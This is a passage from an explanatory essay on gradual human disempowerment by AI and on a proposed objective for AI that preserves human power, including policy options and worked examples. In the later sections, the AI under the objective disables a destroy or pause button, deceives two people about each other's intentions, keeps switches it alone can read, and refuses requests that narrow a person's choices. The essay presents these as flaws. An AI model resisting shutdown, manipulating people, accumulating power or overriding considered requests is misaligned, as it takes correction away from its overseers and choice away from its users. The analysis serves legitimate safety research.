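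The share of government revenue that comes from taxing people would be an imperfect measure of their influence, since Norway gets a large share of its revenue from oil and still treats its people well. A more direct test is whether people can still change outcomes. Researchers could measure how often officials overrule an AI system's recommendations, or how long a government would take to replace a system it was unhappy with. A minister who has the legal power to switch off a welfare system may have no real choice if nobody could pay pensions without it.

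Mowshowitz asks what anyone would do about a bad result. One answer is to decide in advance. A parliament could pass a law now that would give everyone a share of company profits if wages fell below, say, 40 per cent of national income. Voters would secure the payment while employers still need their labour, though a later parliament could repeal the law.

### Taxes, income and ownership

The paper's proposals include a progressive tax on AI revenue, with the proceeds going to people. Mowshowitz points out that it would be hard to say which revenue comes from AI once nearly all work involves it. A tax on all capital income avoids that question. In the last row of the table, a 50 per cent tax brings the 90 people's spending back to 57.5 units, close to the 64 they started with.

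But 45 of those 57.5 units now come from the government. Kulveit and colleagues themselves warn that redistribution can make people dependent on the state. Before automation, an employer who cut wages risked losing staff, whereas a government that cut these payments would lose only votes, and an undemocratic one might lose nothing. Drago and Laine add that a country that taxes AI companies to pay for a basic income could fall behind countries that don't, so governments might have to agree on a minimum tax rate.

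Giving people capital instead of payments would make them somewhat more secure. If the 90 owned 57.5 per cent of all capital, they would have the same income without any transfers, and a government that wanted the money would have to confiscate property. But people could sell their shares or lose them in bad investments, and children would be born with none. A national fund like Norway's solves those problems but puts politicians back in charge of the money. A country could compromise by giving each citizen a share of the fund that pays dividends but can't be sold.

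Drago and Laine would rather keep people economically useful. They want developers to build AI that helps workers instead of replacing them, and later to give everyone AI that serves them personally. This could slow the decline of wages and spread power more widely. But they also expect that companies will eventually get worse results when they keep people involved, and if they are right, tools for workers can only delay their replacement.

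### Limits on AI

The paper also proposes rules that require human oversight of important decisions and restrict what AI systems may do or own. Mowshowitz doubts that governments could enforce them. Companies could move to countries with looser rules, and an AI system that can't own assets could pay a person to hold them for it. Human oversight also accomplishes little if the overseer can't follow the AI's reasoning and risks being replaced for slowing decisions down.

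A ban on AI ownership would do little to hold companies back, whereas requiring a human signature on every decision would put them at a disadvantage. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* observes that companies can compete without letting AI systems own anything, because an owner can let an AI run a business freely and still keep the profits. The ban wouldn't help people who own nothing, but it would keep the income within reach of human voters and tax collectors.

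### Faster democracy

Kulveit and colleagues suggest faster and more representative democratic processes, because elections every few years may be too slow for an economy run by AI. They also warn that direct democracy may not help. If AI systems can shape public opinion, more frequent votes give them more chances to influence the results.

In some countries, citizens can force a national vote by collecting enough signatures. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026), the political scientist David Altman sees these votes as a safety valve for public anger. AI makes them much easier to force, because it can draft the law, find likely supporters and write a different message for each of them. Altman imagines a case in 2029 in which a well-funded group uses fake online personas to pass a law on mass deportation, and the country falls into a constitutional crisis. He proposes watermarks that identify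 AI-generated content, AI platforms run in the public interest and independent audits of algorithms.

The persuasion experiments point to slowing some votes down as another safeguard. If most of a conversation's effect disappears within ten months, a country could hold two votes several months apart on any major change and require a majority in both. This would make a brief campaign much less useful, though it wouldn't stop one that continued until the second vote. It would also delay good decisions, so it suits constitutional changes better than emergencies.

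### AI delegates and whole systems

The paper also suggests giving people AI delegates to represent them that can keep up with other AI systems. So far, delegates have often misjudged what their users want. Even a perfect delegate would have only its user's votes and money to work with, so it would have nothing to bargain with if the user had lost both their income and any real say in government.

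Kulveit and colleagues think solving the problem ultimately requires "ecosystem alignment", which means keeping a whole society of people, companies, governments and AI systems responsive to human values. They say this research field doesn't exist yet, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

As a fallback, Mowshowitz suggests solving alignment first and then asking an aligned AI that is smarter than people for a plan. This could work, but only if society hasn't already taken irreversible steps, such as releasing powerful systems that nobody can recall. The AI would also need a definition of what to preserve, and one candidate is people's power to pursue their own goals.

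## An AI objective based on people's power to pursue their goals

Most of the systems described so far depend on finding out what people want. An AI could instead protect people's ability to get whatever they turn out to want. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes an AI that forms no beliefs about anyone's actual goals. It estimates how many different goals each person could reach if they tried, and acts to keep that number high for everyone. Heitzig and Potham take this approach because people's goals change and behaviour doesn't reliably reveal them.

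### How many goals a person could reach

In this proposal, a goal is a set of situations that a person might want, such as all those in which they live by the sea. The AI has a model that predicts what could follow from each action. It also has a list of possible goals, broad enough that every possible future fulfils at least one.

For each goal, the AI estimates the chance that the person would reach it if they pursued it, allowing for human limitations. People sometimes act out of habit, which includes following social norms such as driving on the right. Otherwise they choose deliberately but make mistakes, taking action $a$ with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q(a)}$. Here $Q(a)$ is the chance of success they expect from the action, given how they think others will behave, and $\beta$ measures how well they choose. With $\beta = 3$, someone choosing between an action certain to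 work and one certain to fail picks the first 95 per cent of the time.

The person's power is then

$$W_h = \log_2 X_h, \qquad X_h = \sum_{g} V_h(g)^{\zeta}$$

where $V_h(g)$ is person $h$'s chance of reaching goal $g$, given what the AI and everyone else are likely to do. $X_h$ is the person's effective number of options, and $W_h$ is their power in bits. Someone who can reliably reach any one of eight goals has 8 options and 3 bits of power. The exponent $\zeta$, usually set to 2, makes uncertain options count for less. A choice between two coin tosses, which offers a one-in-two chance of each of four goals, is worth only $4 \times \tfrac14 = 1$ option.

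### Influence that nobody wants

Earlier measures of power did not require a list of goals. In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv defined "empowerment" as the maximum amount of information that a person's actions can pass to the future state of the world. If the world is predictable, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different futures the person can bring about. Other researchers have since trained AI assistants to increase approximations of a person's empowerment.

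Empowerment counts influence over things nobody cares about. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a robot that can give someone either a board of seven useless switches or an interface for reaching any of four goals. Over three steps, the board scores 9 bits of empowerment and the interface scores 3.7, so a robot that maximized empowerment would offer the switches.

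The paper also examines a measure of how much an observer could learn about a person's goal from what happens. This measure gives the same score to a working interface and to one with its two buttons swapped, even though the person reaches their goal 90 per cent of the time with the first and never with the second. Counting reachable goals avoids both mistakes, but the paper does not claim that any of these measures is a safe objective by itself.

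Two other measures, relative reachability and attainable utility preservation, discourage an AI from closing off possibilities. They measure what the AI's actions rule out for the AI itself, rather than what people are able to do.

### One person's power at another's expense

An assistant can also increase its user's power by reducing someone else's. For example, it might reserve every good meeting room for a manager, so that nobody else can arrange a meeting. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to increase one user's empowerment in small simulated worlds that the user shared with a bystander. In 27 to 96 per cent of the layouts, depending on the conditions, the bystander had less influence than with a reference assistant. More capable assistants didn't always do more damage.

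Heitzig and Potham therefore include everyone in the objective. At each moment, the AI scores the situation as

$$U = -\Big(\sum_h X_h^{-\xi}\Big)^{\eta}$$

and it tries to maximize the expected value of $U_0 + \gamma U_1 + \gamma^2 U_2 + \dots$, where $\gamma$ is slightly below 1 and gives later moments a little less weight. The score is always negative, and closer to zero is better. The number $\xi$ sets how much the AI favours people with few options, and $\eta$ how much it avoids trading power at one time for power at another.

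Suppose a town's AI can spend a budget on a road, which helps Ana because she has a car, or on buses, which help both Ana and Ben. With $\xi$ and $\eta$ both set to 1:

| | Ana's options | Ben's options | Sum of power | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 32 | 1 | 5 + 0 = 5 bits | −(1/32 + 1) = −1.03 |
| Buses | 4 | 4 | 2 + 2 = 4 bits | −(1/4 + 1/4) = −0.5 |

The road has the higher sum, but the buses have the higher score. Giving Ana any number of extra options would not change this, because Ben's lack of choice alone brings the road's score down to −1.

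### Where the formula comes from

The 2025 paper chose much of this formula to produce particular incentives. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, start from explicit requirements and prove what follows from them. The most important are these:

| Requirement | Effect on the formula |
|---|---|
| If a goal is equally reachable in two situations, it doesn't affect which gives the person more power | Power depends on a sum over goals |
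| Shifting some chance of success from a less reachable goal to a more reachable one increases power | $\zeta$ must be above 1 |
| Reducing every chance by the same proportion never changes which situation is better | Each chance is raised to a fixed power |
| Power over two unrelated parts of life adds up | Power is a logarithm, since 4 options in one part and 8 in the other make 32 combinations |
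| Moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one is an improvement, and adding an all-powerful person changes nothing | People enter through $X_h^{-\xi}$, with $\xi$ above 0 |

Both versions give less weight to goals that take longer to reach. The new version adds a setting for how strongly the AI avoids uncertainty. If that setting is 1, the AI ranks prospects as the 2025 formula would, given the same chances of reaching each goal.

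These requirements leave the exact numbers open, and the choice of $\xi$ matters a lot. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham set it to 1 so that the AI wouldn't take away a person's last choice between two options to benefit someone else. But this protection can fail when more than one other person benefits. If three people have two options each, the score is −1.5. Leaving Ben with one option and the other two people with five each raises it to −1.4.

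According to the 2026 paper, $\xi$ must be at least $\log_2(k+1)$ to protect one person's last choice against gains for $k$ others who start with the same two options. For a million people, that is about 20. At that level the AI would give almost no weight to anyone except the people with the fewest options, much as Rawls recommended. So the designers still have to decide how much one person may lose for the benefit of many.

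Giving equal weight to each person's power also doesn't guarantee equal shares of resources. If half of a resource gives a person a quarter of a bit of power and all of it gives one bit, the AI would give all of it to one person rather than split it between two.

### A key, a door and one simulated person

To test the idea, Heitzig and Potham built a small grid world in which a locked door separated a simulated person from their goal. A robot could open the door but wasn't given the goal, so it treated every open square as a place the person might want to reach. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and then step out of the way.

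This shows that an AI can give a person useful help even if its objective doesn't include that person's goal. But the world contained only one person, so the experiment couldn't test how the AI would treat several. The 2026 paper adds proofs instead of experiments, and a planned companion paper will cover estimating power in larger worlds.

### Why it would take orders

The papers' other predictions come from calculations on very small examples. In one, the AI can do task A or task B, and the person wants one of them done. If the AI just does A, the person has one option. If it promises to do A when they press one button and B when they press another, they have $2p^2$ options, where $p$ is their chance of pressing the right button. This is above 1 if $p$ is above 0.71, so the AI would offer the buttons and follow the person's order. If the person pressed the wrong button more than about three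 times in ten, the AI would choose the task for them instead of offering the buttons.

The 2025 model assumes that people expect the worst from the AI unless it has ruled that out. Heitzig and Potham chose this assumption to encourage promises rather than to be realistic.

People can also give the wrong order, so the AI would sometimes ask for confirmation. Suppose a person gives the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time and each step of delay reduces the value of success by 1 per cent. With one confirmation, they order the right task and confirm it 81 per cent of the time, order and confirm the wrong one 1 per cent of the time, and otherwise start again. After accounting for delay, their score for each task is 0.96, compared with 0.89 with no confirmation and slightly less than 0.96 with two. In the 2026 paper, the AI therefore asks once. In the 2025 version, it asked twice because the calculation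 left out the delay in the first attempt.

This calculation includes only the person's power while they are giving the order. An AI that also valued their later power would ask more often before doing anything irreversible, because the person can no longer choose otherwise once it obeys.

The AI would also limit the number of options it offers. If $\zeta$ is 2 and $\beta$ is 3, the best menu has about 19 items, although the person would pick the item they wanted only about 53 per cent of the time. An AI that maximized empowerment in the 2005 sense would make the menu as long as possible.

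### When it would refuse

If the AI follows orders, this resolves much of the conflict between keeping options open and giving people what they ask for. Suppose a student has a 50 per cent chance of entering each of five careers, and wants to be a doctor. The AI could guarantee medicine or raise the other four chances to 75 per cent each. Guaranteeing medicine gives the student 2 options, while helping with the others gives 2.5. Promising to guarantee whichever career the student names gives 5. The AI would therefore make that promise, and then help the student become a doctor.

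The conflict remains when the request itself would reduce the person's later power. In another of the 2025 examples, the AI decides whether to give someone a pill that would put them in a permanent coma. If the person otherwise has 100 options, the AI provides the pill only if their chance of taking it at any step is below about one in a million. Most people would probably want that. But similar reasoning counts against any request that permanently narrows someone's choices, including a sterilization they have thought about for years.

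The AI would also protect itself, since people lose its help if they destroy it. It would usually disable a destroy button but leave a pause button working. In one 2026 calculation, where the AI's help raises a person's power from 90 to 100, the AI leaves the pause button working only if the chance that the person presses it at any step is below about one in eleven. The AI would therefore disable the pause button if people were likely to press it often. This is a serious flaw, because people may want to stop an AI when its model of the world is wrong, and the AI would use that same model to decide whether to let them.

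Heitzig and Potham suggest making the AI plan for a small chance that it will break down or start working against people. They propose this mainly to stop people from becoming dependent on the AI, but planning for that chance should also give the AI a reason to keep an off switch available. They haven't calculated how large the chance would need to be.

The AI might also deceive people. Suppose two people each decide whether to give way to the other. If both give way, each has a three-in-four chance of reaching their goal. If only one does, that person has a one-in-three chance and the other is certain to succeed. If neither does, each has a one-in-six chance. By making each believe that the other won't give way, the AI gets both to give way. With $\zeta = 2$, this scores −3.6, compared with −10 when their beliefs are correct and only one gives way. The 2025 paper says the better result "might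 justify" the manipulation, but also proposes a penalty for letting people's beliefs about each other differ from the AI's own predictions.

### Who writes the list of goals

The list of possible goals also contains value judgments. Suppose a town can open either a cinema that shows eight films or a clinic that treats eight illnesses. If the list has a separate goal for each film but only one for getting treatment, the cinema adds eight options and the clinic adds one. A list with a goal for treating each illness but only one for seeing a film would reverse the result. Similarly, near-copies of an answer can change which answer wins when developers train a chatbot. Counting options also compares people's gains by assuming that reaching a goal is worth the same to everyone.

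Heitzig and Potham hope to derive the list from what language models have learned about people's goals in general. As an alternative, the 2026 paper suggests making every possible state of the world a goal. Then nobody has to write a list, but somebody must still decide how finely the model divides the world into states. The 2025 paper had rejected a similar idea partly because it wouldn't work well as the model became more detailed.

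An AI that helped build its own model could also end up with goals that are easy for it to provide. Heitzig and Potham warn of such "wishful thinking" and call for independent researchers to look for failures. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues mention a companion manuscript on how an AI with this kind of objective could manipulate its own list of goals.

### Power over other people

A person's goals may involve controlling others. Heitzig and Potham expect the AI's aversion to inequality to make it reluctant to give people the means to harm others, but they acknowledge that they haven't studied how people can affect each other's power.

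This is harder because the AI does not try to learn anyone's actual goals. When it estimates Ben's chances, it averages over everything Ana might want, treating her possible goals as equally likely. If one of her 100 possible goals is to lock Ben in his house, and she would succeed if she tried, that goal lowers his estimated chances by only about 1 per cent, even if she has decided to do it.

The objective doesn't limit the AI's own power either. In one of the 2025 examples, the AI opens boxes of switches, some with labels that only it can read. It hands over the switches a person can use but keeps the larger number that the person can't, and so gains more power than they do. It has no reason to use the switches it keeps in this case. But the proposal also has the AI occasionally choose a lower-scoring action, in case the formula leaves out something important, so it might still flip a dangerous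 switch by mistake.

### Combining power with what people ask for

Heitzig and Potham allow the AI to consider people's actual goals. In 2026 they suggested giving more weight to goals that a person seems more likely to have, and adjusting how quickly the AI learns these weights. The faster it learns, the more it resembles an ordinary assistant and the more harm it can do by guessing wrong.

They also suggest using power as a constraint. The AI would help people with what they ask for, but it couldn't take actions that it expected to reduce people's combined power in the long run. This looks more practical than maximizing power. A rough estimate of power may be enough to rule out a large loss, whereas an AI that maximizes an estimate will tend to exploit the estimate's errors. But the constraint would still depend on the list of goals and on the value of $\xi$, and sometimes no available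 action may satisfy it.

Measuring people's power could be useful even if no AI aims to increase it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose checking a deployed system's records to see how often users reach their goals, compared with how often they would by chance. A public agency, for example, could track this for its benefits system and investigate if applicants' choices began to make less difference to what they received. The agency would need reliable information about what each applicant was trying to get. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also say the result should be used as a measurement, not as a training target.
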